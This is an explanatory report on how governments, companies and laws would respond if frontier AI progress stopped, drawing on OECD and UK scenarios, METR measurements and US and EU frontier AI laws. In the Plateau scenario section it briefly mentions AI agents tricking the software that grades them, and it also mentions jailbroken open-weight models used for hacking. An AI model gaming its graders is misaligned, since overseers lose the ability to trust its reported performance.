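# What a complete stop in AI progress would mean for governance

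## What it would mean for AI progress to stop

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and software, answering questions and operating a computer. Researchers call the most capable of these systems at any given time frontier models. Frontier models improved quickly for more than a decade and were still improving through 2026, and much of the debate about how to govern AI concerns systems more capable than existing ones. One proposal is a pause, in which companies would deliberately stop developing more capable AI, either voluntarily or because governments required it. Progress could in principle also stop without anyone deciding that it should. Governments, regulators and companies would then face a fixed level of capability, and people disagree about whether this would make a deliberate pause more likely, less likely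 or pointless.

### A stop and the events that resemble it

A complete stop is a lasting state that nobody chose, in which no new AI system is more capable than the best existing one. This scenario is hypothetical, and several other events superficially resemble it.

In a slowdown, new frontier models still beat old ones, but by less or after a longer wait, so anyone making rules for frontier models still has to plan for further improvement. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and has no category for a stop. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise forecasts that one widely used measure of AI ability, which had been growing about tenfold a year, will keep growing but more slowly from 2026 or 2027.

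A plateau is a period without clear gains in capability. It may be temporary, or better tests might show that capability was still rising, and while it lasts it is hard to distinguish from a stop. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau. Some of the experts consulted for it expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but still thought that AI would match or surpass human abilities in later decades.

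In a market crash, investors lose confidence and AI companies lose access to money. The field has already been through AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest after AI failed to meet expectations. A crash can contribute to a stop in AI progress, but research can continue on less money, and progress could also stop while money is plentiful.

A pause differs from all of these because somebody decides on it. Whoever imposes a pause can set its terms, exempt some kinds of work and, unlike with a stop, call it off.

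### What drives progress, and how each driver could fail

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped produce, names compute, data and algorithms as three inputs to frontier progress. Investment pays for all three.

Compute means the hardware and processing that go into building and running a model. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to fit a large body of data. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that triggers legal requirements.

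Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Companies pay for that growth because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. Compute could stop driving progress either because companies become unable to add more of it or because adding more no longer makes models better.

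Hobbs and colleagues cite projections that make an early physical limit look unlikely. By 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading OpenAI model of 2023. Electricity supply would start to limit training at about that point, since such a run might draw 6 gigawatts, and all data centres in the United States today draw roughly 20 gigawatts.

It is less certain that adding compute will keep producing useful improvements. Scaling laws describe past data, and the technical scores they predict may not correspond to anything users value. OpenAI discontinued its very large model GPT-4.5, although Bengio and colleagues note that it had improved in line with the scaling laws. Sceptics took GPT-4.5 and its successor GPT-5 as signs of a ceiling on progress. Hobbs and colleagues report that others strongly dispute this because both models scored substantially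 higher than their predecessors on a range of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), although users did not prefer them in blind comparisons.

Since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, to teach models to reason step by step. The compute used for this training grew about tenfold a year from a small base. According to estimates in the OECD paper, it will reach the limit of the total supply of training compute during 2026, after which it can grow only as fast as that supply, about fourfold a year. Gains from reinforcement learning also appear to carry over to other kinds of task less well than gains from ordinary training. Both points are better evidence for a slowdown than for a stop.

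Data could run short sooner than compute. The public internet holds about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and the largest training sets already approach that amount. Developers can turn to images and video, or use models to generate training material. Generated material works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Computers can't check creative writing or strategic planning in the same way, so errors can compound from one generation of models to the next. A data shortage would therefore probably stop progress in some fields but not in others.

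Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into capability. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is efficiency, or how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Between 2012 and 2023 the required amount halved roughly every eight months, a little under a threefold improvement a year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year. This driver of AI progress would fail if researchers had already found the easiest ideas. It might also fail if compute were limited, because on one analysis the most important recent ideas bring little benefit except in large models. Another analysis finds that limits on compute would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

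Investment is the driver of AI progress that could fail most suddenly. The compute for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million, and estimates for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut investment sharply. Bengio and colleagues expect that training compute would then grow much more slowly and capability gains would depend more on algorithms.

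A rough calculation shows that such a crash would fall far short of a stop. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency together multiply a developer's effective compute by fifteen each year. If compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still triple every year, which is about two-fifths of the earlier rate measured in doublings. Effective compute would stay level only if training budgets shrank by about two-thirds every year or the crash ended the research that improves efficiency. This calculation assumes that efficiency gains do not depend on growing compute. The two analyses of algorithmic progress reach different conclusions on that point, so the estimate is at the high end of the range for continued progress.

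### What a stop freezes and what continues

If AI progress stopped completely, the best capability available anywhere would stay fixed, but the price of a given capability could keep falling. Between 2022 and 2024, the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on one test of language understanding fell by a factor of 280. Models can also get smaller without getting worse. OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions, and human raters preferred it to a predecessor a hundred times its size. Chips improve separately, with performance per dollar rising about 30% a year, or nearly fourfold over five years.

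Cheaper chips that accumulate during a halt are one form of overhang, meaning unused resources that could make progress abrupt once it resumes. They would help after a stop if the price of compute had been the obstacle, but would do little if extra compute had stopped improving models.

Products can also improve, because developers can fit an unchanged model with better software, interfaces and safeguards. And existing systems would continue to spread into firms, public services and daily life. This process, called diffusion, is far from complete. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval,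 integration and physician training, so a hospital could still be introducing its first one years after AI progress stopped.

On the strictest reading of a stop, algorithmic efficiency also stops improving, so a given capability never becomes cheaper to train. Few authors mean this. Hobbs and colleagues let diffusion and application development continue in their stalled world, and Bengio and colleagues define the same scenario by capabilities that remain largely unchanged. Neither text assumes that costs or efficiency stay fixed. The closest is a remark in the OECD paper that algorithmic innovation might dry up as it did in past AI winters. The strict version requires more to go wrong, since researchers would have to run out of ways to make models cheaper as well as better.

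On the looser and more common reading, efficiency can keep improving after the frontier stops. If it does while budgets hold steady, developers have more effective compute every year, so the frontier can stay where it is only if additional effective compute no longer increases capability there. Progress would continue below the frontier. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if efficiency grows at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A compute threshold written for today's frontier models would then miss later models of the same ability.

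### The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario

The OECD paper contains a detailed description of a stop, but as a working paper it does not represent the OECD's official views. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and wrote four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

In the stalled scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have extensive knowledge, can do some university-level mathematics and quickly finish a range of tasks that would take a person hours. They still fabricate information, lose coherence on longer tasks, form no robust memories and need people to supply context and check the results. Robots handle simple tasks in controlled settings, or more complex ones after extensive targeted training.

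The paper describes a stop in progress using the OECD's nine AI capability indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. All nine scores stay approximately the same between 2025 and 2030. Two variants each raise a single indicator by one level.

| Indicator | Progress Stalls, 2030 | Variant A: narrow tool | Variant B: simple agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
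| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In Variant A, reinforcement learning makes AI better at narrow problems such as coding, theorem proving or support for medical diagnosis, but the improvement does not carry over to other work. In Variant B, systems become better at monitoring their own reasoning (metacognition), which lets them carry out simple computer tasks for a user with acceptable reliability. Neither variant quite meets the definition of a complete stop, since some frontier capabilities still improve. Both are still useful because a real stall would probably be as uneven as the progress before it.

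Most of the causes the paper lists are technical. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop bringing gains, developers might hit limits on compute or data, and an innovation comparable to the transformer (the model design behind today's language models) might not arrive in time. Investment might also collapse, or public caution might hold back adoption and development. The paper's list also includes the possibility that "policy deliberately or unintentionally stalls development".

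That last cause can make a stop difficult to distinguish from a pause. A government that deliberately stalls development has imposed a pause, which raises the political questions of who agreed to it, who enforces it and who may lift it. Policies that stall development unintentionally are harder to classify. Concerns about water use temporarily halted a Google data centre project in Chile, though nobody involved was trying to limit AI capabilities. If enough such decisions about water, power and trade brought progress to a standstill, it would count as a stop because nobody had chosen it. Governments could still undo it by changing those decisions, which they could not do with a technical limit.

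Hobbs and colleagues give five reasons why the OECD scenario, in which capabilities stay "largely unchanged", is plausible: scaling may be yielding weaker gains than developers anticipated, reasoning training may not generalise beyond mathematics and coding, compute and data may run into limits early, new algorithms may fail to appear, and AI may not deliver meaningful productivity gains. They also give two reasons against it: past trends make it likely that some algorithmic innovations will advance capabilities before 2030, and even disappointing returns from scaling and reasoning training should bring at least incremental improvement. The reasons in favour are mostly possibilities, without the record of steady gains that supports the reasons against. The reasons against are strongest when applied to a complete stop, because a single small improvement at the frontier would end it. Very small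 gains would still fit the OECD scenario.

The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios because its authors considered the uncertainties too great. The experts they consulted had expectations for 2030 that matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though some thought a halt was plausible.

Bengio and colleagues reprint the four scenarios in shortened form and call all of them plausible by 2030. They use them to show how widely expert opinion diverges and to argue that governments should plan for several futures. Their summary keeps the technical causes of a stall and the fall in investment but omits public caution and policy. The shortened version, which reached a wider audience, therefore describes something closer to a stop in the strict sense, one that nobody chooses.

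### Why the level of the stop matters

If AI progress stopped, AI would remain as capable as it was on the day of the stop. A description of the stalled world therefore goes out of date as long as progress continues, and the OECD scenario's figures for software work already have.

Those figures use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. It describes how difficult the tasks are and not how long the system runs, since AI usually finishes faster than a person would. METR has a model attempt more than 200 tasks of known or estimated length and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

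p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, p is one half.

Hobbs and colleagues took the best software figure available to them, 137 minutes, and assumed that progress would end at double that level. In their stalled scenario, AI succeeds half the time on software tasks of about 4 hours. The same rule gave them 3 hours for hard mathematics problems, 4 minutes for navigating websites and 3 minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm.

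AI passed the OECD scenario's software level within months. In a March analysis of its own statistical methods, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Taken at face value, that is about three times the level the scenario assumes for 2030, with AI progress stalled.

However, the two numbers come from different tests. METR (2026) had replaced its task suite in January, and that change alone raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Doubling the newer figure, as the OECD paper did with the older one, gives a stall level of about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 is still at about 1.7 times that level.

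The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary of METR's data, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In the March analysis, most alternative ways of fitting the curve lowered the estimate, by up to 35%. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, no higher than the adjusted stall level. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a few research-engineering tasks at which Opus 4.6 excelled, and it thought those scores looked legitimate.

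Opus 4.6 alone would therefore leave some doubt, but the result for a later model removes much of it. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Metavert reports the estimate as about 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1, so even the low end exceeds 7 hours. As of October 2026, METR's data file had no figures for newer frontier models. A stop then would have frozen AI well above the level the OECD scenario assumed, at least in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the fields from which METR draws most of its tasks. METR's results give no reason to revise the scenario's low scores for robots and physical work.

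A stop now would leave governments with more capable systems than the stalled ones the OECD describes. Those need a person nearby for any long task, while the systems of 2026 need one less often, at least in software. Some hazards would also remain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those models would still exist after a stop, and falling costs would put the same abilities within reach of more people each year.

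## What institutions would do after a stop

No government or company has yet faced a complete stop in AI progress, so the evidence about what they would do comes from scenarios, commentators' expectations and laws that would still be in force. Four responses recur in this evidence. Officials may shift their attention from frontier models to ordinary product rules and to resilience, the ability of businesses and public services to withstand attacks and failures. They may loosen rules or spend public money to restart growth. They may rescue AI companies after a market crash. Governments may also pass emergency laws if people misuse models that anyone can download. One country could go through several of these responses within a few years.

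### The "Plateau" scenario

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five scenarios for the period to 2029, each with two endings. "The Plateau" describes a stall in detail. In it, developers use up the high-quality data on the internet, after which extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns. They also struggle to train agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for a user, because the agents often learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task. Meanwhile a trade war between the United States and China raises the cost of American data centres, and investors lose their enthusiasm for ever larger projects.

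The first signs come in late 2025, when even the big AI companies look worried and find it harder to pay for data centres. Governments don't restrict frontier models in response, and European states announce projects worth billions of euros in the hope of catching up. International discussion moves to resilience. Officials encourage businesses to use cybersecurity tools, help citizens recognise deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and begin to agree on a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD.

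By mid-2026 the largest public models have used well over 10^27 FLOP, because companies paid for the data centres before the downturn. Capabilities flatten further by the end of the year. Developers turn to distillation, using large models to train smaller ones with similar abilities, and capable models begin to run on phones and laptops. Some companies release the weights of older or smaller models, so anyone can download and adapt them. Policymakers stop expecting AI to give any country a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades.

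In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts one last training run, with five times the compute of any public model. The result determines which of the two endings happens.

In "A Bright Winter" the run disappoints because the new agent is only modestly more reliable and modestly better at planning. FrontierAI's chief executive mentions a possible AI winter in an interview, AI shares plunge and several highly valued start-ups fail to raise money. Only the biggest companies, with established customers in business and government, are well placed to survive. The technology still continues to spread. Open-weight models keep prices low, doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses where the law allows their use, and scheduling assistants have built-in safeguards against double booking. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves with AI. Investors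 cautiously return during 2028, and by 2029 people increasingly see AI as just another tool. Özcan and colleagues describe no major new AI law in this ending. Institutions manage the technology through product safeguards, professional practice and security work.

In "Decentralised Mayhem" the run succeeds and progress resumes. FrontierAI's system can work reliably for longer periods, and rival firms hire away the company's researchers to learn how. Policymakers regard the system as an isolated success and largely overlook its implications. Four months later OmniAI, a fictional American company known for open-weight models, has an equally good system. The system is very persuasive and can find obscure software vulnerabilities, so OmniAI hesitates before publishing the model. It withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections against malicious fine-tuning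 (further training that could remove the safeguards). Civil society groups renew their calls for regulation, but governments decline, especially in the European Union (EU), because open-weight models help them run public services without sending sensitive data abroad.

A research collective breaks the model's protections in December 2027, and uncensored versions soon circulate online. Criminals use them to automate hacking, and ransomware disrupts retailers, logistics networks and local governments. In early 2028 attackers compromise thousands of American servers. The US authorities contain the breach by shutting down the infected infrastructure, at a cost of billions. NATO turns its cyber defence centre into a round-the-clock coordination hub, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency police powers. The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass matching laws that ban open publication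 of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the laws don't affect the copies already online. Companies that kept their models closed sell defensive AI to small businesses, which resent having to pay for it.

The dates in this story are already wrong, since frontier models kept improving through 2026. Neither ending is a complete stop, because the last run brings modest gains even in "A Bright Winter". The calm of that ending depends on how little its models can do. Nobody there uses AI to create a new biological weapon, partly because specialised models still can't accurately simulate specific viral mutations. A stop at the level of 2026 would be less reassuring, since some developers can no longer rule out that their models would help people make such weapons.

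"Decentralised Mayhem" is more useful as a warning about timing. In it, governments could have acted when FrontierAI's system appeared or when OmniAI hesitated over publishing its own, but they had grown used to a plateau and saw open-weight models mainly as a way to save money. A similar sequence could follow even if a stop never ended. As efficiency improved, more developers could afford to build models as capable as the best existing one, and any of them could publish the result.

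### Two British scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, has written two sets of AI scenarios, the first for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Each set includes one disappointing future. In "AI Disappoints", from the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), developers cannot make their systems accurate enough. Delays to several prominent products cause an "AI bust" in 2025 and a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030 AI has improved somewhat but usually needs close supervision, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use partly autonomous agents. Many researchers think they could fix the remaining problems if funding returned.

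Public attention also moves elsewhere. Some companies hide the AI in their products because customers distrust it, and the Government Office for Science warns that this could make those products harder to regulate. Ordinary product rules would then depend on regulators knowing which products contain AI.

The 2025 bust did not happen, and the scenario's successor starts from a much higher level of capability. In "Slow Burn", from the UK Government's 2026 set of scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because compute, suitable data and existing model designs all become constraints. Progress does not stop, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The scenario has the lowest possible capability score, 1 out of 5, but the UK Government defines a 1 as systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

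A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in Britain and puts many start-ups out of business, but it doesn't cause a recession. Developers then put more effort into products and infrastructure than into better models, and they compete mainly on price. This favours China, which has more energy and manufacturing capacity than its rivals. Governments restrict trade in critical AI inputs more often. Organisations limit how much autonomy they give to AI because they worry about legal liability, reliability and public acceptance, and populist parties campaign against its use.

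The two scenarios differ on safety research. In "AI Disappoints", the slow pace gives researchers time for several breakthroughs, while in "Slow Burn", cuts in investment hold safety research back. Both effects are plausible, and the balance would probably depend on who funds the research. AI companies could cut their safety teams after a crash, whereas a publicly funded institute would be less exposed to cuts, at least until the next budget.

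The UK Government warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a later breakthrough, because developers would keep looking for model designs that rely less on scale. The earlier scenario, by contrast, allows for significant advances after 2030 but doesn't describe them. A government that took the warning seriously would keep testing new models even during a long plateau.

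Researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to 32 members of the public in three places, and the participants preferred "AI Disappoints" because it frightened them least. Some thought it ideal, while others wanted to relax the constraints on AI somewhat to get more out of it. With so few participants, the study shows only that people can draw different policy conclusions from the same stall.

Neither set of scenarios predicts what the British government would do. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out UK policy so that officials could test their own ideas against each future. The policy advice it attached to "AI Disappoints" gives a better indication, and much of it concerns economic growth.

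### Restarting growth

A government that had counted on better AI to raise productivity would have to get more out of the models it already had. For "AI Disappoints", the Government Office for Science suggests helping organisations overcome barriers to adoption, such as missing skills. It also suggests that ministers consider preserving the country's AI skills and infrastructure through the slump, in case progress resumes. In "The Plateau", European governments go further by spending more on AI projects while American investment is drying up.

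Legal rules can also slow adoption, so governments could try to loosen them. The American technology industry already argues for this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence about the size of any gain. The industry could make the same argument just as easily after a stop, because it doesn't require models to improve.

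Loosening rules would be riskier in some areas than in others. Removing a duplicated reporting requirement might speed up adoption with little added risk. Removing safeguards against misuse would be harder to justify, because existing hazards would remain after a stop. *The future of AI*, the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, concludes that no future is business as usual, because wide adoption of current AI is enough to change work and cultural institutions. It recommends stronger cybersecurity, economic structures and information systems in every scenario, including the one in which AI stalls.

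### Rescue after a crash

If share prices collapsed, governments would also have to decide whether to save AI companies. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, Hendrix (2025) discussed this with the journalist Brian Merchant and Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. West pointed to a remark by OpenAI's chief financial officer about a government "backstop" for financing its data centres. OpenAI quickly tried to withdraw the remark, but West said the company had already called for federal loan guarantees in published letters. Merchant noted that the Trump administration had taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and he could imagine it doing something similar for OpenAI.

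Cummings expected the administration to try to push share prices back up before it helped people who had lost their jobs. He thought the government should instead let prices fall if investors had overestimated profits, and pay for unemployment insurance, food aid and health coverage, which also keep consumer spending from collapsing. High public debt and interest rates would limit either approach. West wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, particularly against the large cloud companies, and more public money for basic research. These are commentators' expectations and preferences from November 2025, not official policy.

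The case for a rescue would depend partly on who held the losses, and a government would find it harder to refuse one the more lenders and utilities a failure threatened. Cummings thought a crash would resemble the dot-com bust, perhaps a little worse, and would do less damage than the 2008 financial crisis. Most American households have more wealth in their homes than in shares, and in 2008 falling house prices also damaged banks around the world. West was less reassured, because large technology companies had paid for most of the early data centres from their own cash, but newer projects relied more on debt, and some deals could leave local utilities and taxpayers with the bill.

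A stop in progress would weaken one reason for a rescue. West observed that the US government already treats AI as strategically significant, and part of that significance lies in what future models might do. If officials concluded that no better models were coming, as they largely do in "The Plateau", they would have less reason to save a company's research programme. They might still keep its data centres and services running because hospitals, businesses and public offices depended on them. A government that took a stake in a developer would also gain some influence over whether the company resumed larger training runs.

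### Which existing rules would still apply

Many rules for frontier AI would still bind companies after a stop, but some would no longer have anything to apply to, depending on what triggers each duty. Developers would still release cheaper, smaller and modified models, so a rule that covers every qualifying release would continue to apply.

Company frameworks are the most likely to go partly unused. Several frontier developers have published policies that list dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model has them. After a stop, the provisions for capabilities that no model had reached would have no effect. Safeguards for capabilities that models already had would still apply, and the UK Government, citing Anthropic, notes that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025. But a company that adopted its framework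 voluntarily could weaken it, and might want to if a crash had left it short of money.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act limits that freedom. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that these large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They could still loosen the framework after a stop, but they would have to publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first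 violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Most of the Act's other duties don't depend on AI progress. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must renew their registration at least every two years and, under current guidance, send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only the transparency reports depend on there being a new or substantially modified frontier model.

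Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits would continue after a stop for as long as a company remained covered, which makes the requirement one of the more durable provisions in this scenario. It is also one of the latest to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027 for the disclosure and whistleblower duties, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audits. If AI progress stopped before then, the best models would already exist when the audits began.

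The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The duties cover models already on the market, so they would still apply after a stop.

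| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Dormant or less active after a stop | Still binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | In use; partly voluntary | Safeguards for capabilities no model has reached | Safeguards for capabilities models already have |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply; older models have until August 2027 | Notification of new models above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
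| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Reports on new or substantially modified models | Incident reports, yearly framework review, quarterly risk summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Reports on new or substantially modified models | Incident reports, yearly framework update, yearly audit |

California has had a law similar to New York's RAISE Act, SB 53, since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it imposes the same basic duties but allows 15 days to report an incident instead of New York's 72 hours. New York has opened its registration portal, and in November its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit.

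Federal law could still override state AI laws. At the end of November 2026, the attempts to override them consisted of an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since released an outline under which more protective state laws would stay in force.

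A crash alone would probably not exempt the leading companies from the state laws. OpenAI was heading towards $20 billion in annual revenue in late 2025, and it would have to lose more than 97% of that to fall below New York's $500 million threshold. The revenue test is more likely to exempt newcomers, particularly once the same capability costs less to build.

### How long a compute threshold would hold

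If efficiency keeps improving after a stop, new models will need less and less compute to reach the same ability, and will eventually fall below any fixed compute threshold.

Suppose that the best model at the time of the stop took C₀ FLOP to train and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer could match the model with

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and this amount drops below a legal threshold T when

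t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g).

For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP and an improvement of threefold a year, the required compute falls below New York's threshold of 10^26 after about 1.5 years. It falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 3.6 years. The full range of estimates, from two- to sixfold, gives the following times:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Below 10^26 FLOP after | Below 10^25 FLOP after |
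|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| Threefold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Sixfold | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |

The original model stays covered however long the stop lasts, because the compute used to train it doesn't change. The law would not cover new models with the same abilities, including those from developers with less experience of managing the risks. On the strict reading of a stop, g equals 1 and the threshold stays effective indefinitely. Efficiency gains could also slow without better frontier models to learn from, so the times in the table may be too short.

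Some details of the laws would delay the problem. New York counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that kept modifying a model could push it back over the compute threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final Act replaced that text with a definition modelled on California's, and the published summaries of it mention only the 10^26 threshold.

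The emergency ban in "Decentralised Mayhem" would face the same difficulty. FrontierAI's last run uses at least 5×10^27 FLOP, so with threefold yearly efficiency gains, a developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 3.6 years, or around 2031. Anyone could then legally publish a model as capable as the one that had alarmed governments.

The EU can adapt more easily than the American states. Its AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above it. New York's lawmakers wrote 10^26 into the statute, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. After a stop, legislators would have to revisit these laws when AI no longer seemed to be changing.

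## The view that a stop would weaken support for a pause

Under a pause, companies would give up revenue, and perhaps a lead over foreign rivals, to guard against what future models might do. If AI progress stopped, voters and officials might no longer see a reason to accept those losses. Governments might also trust advocates of a pause less, and donors might have less to give them.

### From a plateau to complacency

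Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, called plateaus a perilous time for safety regulation. He argued that politicians notice new abilities and new ways to cause harm, both of which become rarer on a plateau. Officials may then feel relieved and lose interest in new rules. This can happen even if their views on AI stay the same, because they always have other problems to deal with.

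Companies would want growth to resume, and Leicht expected the industry to press governments to cut safeguards, arguing that this would boost innovation and end the plateau. The argument might persuade ministers even if safeguards had nothing to do with the plateau. Less testing would not relieve a shortage of training data, for instance. But ministers would have few other quick measures to offer, and the American industry already makes a similar case against state AI laws.

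Advocates of strict rules often predict severe harm, and Leicht argued that a plateau could seem to prove them wrong. He called this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect and thought people would also mistrust anything the same advocates proposed later. His examples were that the next language models might not help bioterrorists much, or that AI agents might not arrive within a few years. Agents have since arrived, and some developers can no longer rule out the biological risk, so a stop now would discredit other warnings, such as those about AI that escapes human control or replaces most workers.

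That reaction would be only partly fair. Many warnings describe what a system could do if someone built it, and a stop would not show whether such a system would be dangerous. It would count against forecasts of when the system would arrive, especially confident ones. Suppose one advocate gave a 90% chance of a dangerous system by 2030 and another gave 50%. If no such system appears, the first had allowed a 10% chance of that outcome and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the second by five to one. Leicht therefore advised advocates to hedge their predictions and to mention the possibility of plateaus in advance. He wanted governments to build expertise useful at any pace of progress.

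Leicht's 2024 argument was about AI rules in general, and he does not favour a pause. In the 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he argued that pausing AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. His 2024 argument still applies to a pause, and more strongly than to most rules, because a pause restricts only models that don't exist yet. A law on incident reports, for example, deals with existing models.

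He also expected any plateau to be temporary and thought cheaper computing power might make progress faster afterwards, so he considered complacency dangerous. If the stop were lasting, officials would be right to worry less about future models. Support for a pause could fall in either case, because officials would not know at the time how long the stop would last.

### What a crash would do to safety work

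A fall in AI share prices could also cut funding for AI safety research and advocacy. Some large donors have held stakes in technology companies such as Meta and Anthropic, so a crash would reduce their wealth just as public interest was fading. Other speculative investments often fall at the same time, so diversifying gives donors limited protection. Organisations would cancel projects and lose staff. Critics would call anyone who had urged caution an alarmist who had believed in a bubble. New laws would be harder to pass for some years because the issue no longer seemed urgent.

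AI companies' share prices could fall sharply even if AI kept improving. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about half its market value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. When investors already expect very fast growth, a company can disappoint them even while its models and revenue improve.

Researchers and lawmakers might not be able to use the extra time from a lull to prepare for advanced AI if they had less money and governments no longer listened to them. The leading developers would probably keep trying to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and a shortage of money might only delay such AI from 2030 to 2040. This argument is a guess about how people would behave. The British "AI Disappoints" scenario assumes instead that safety researchers use the time well.

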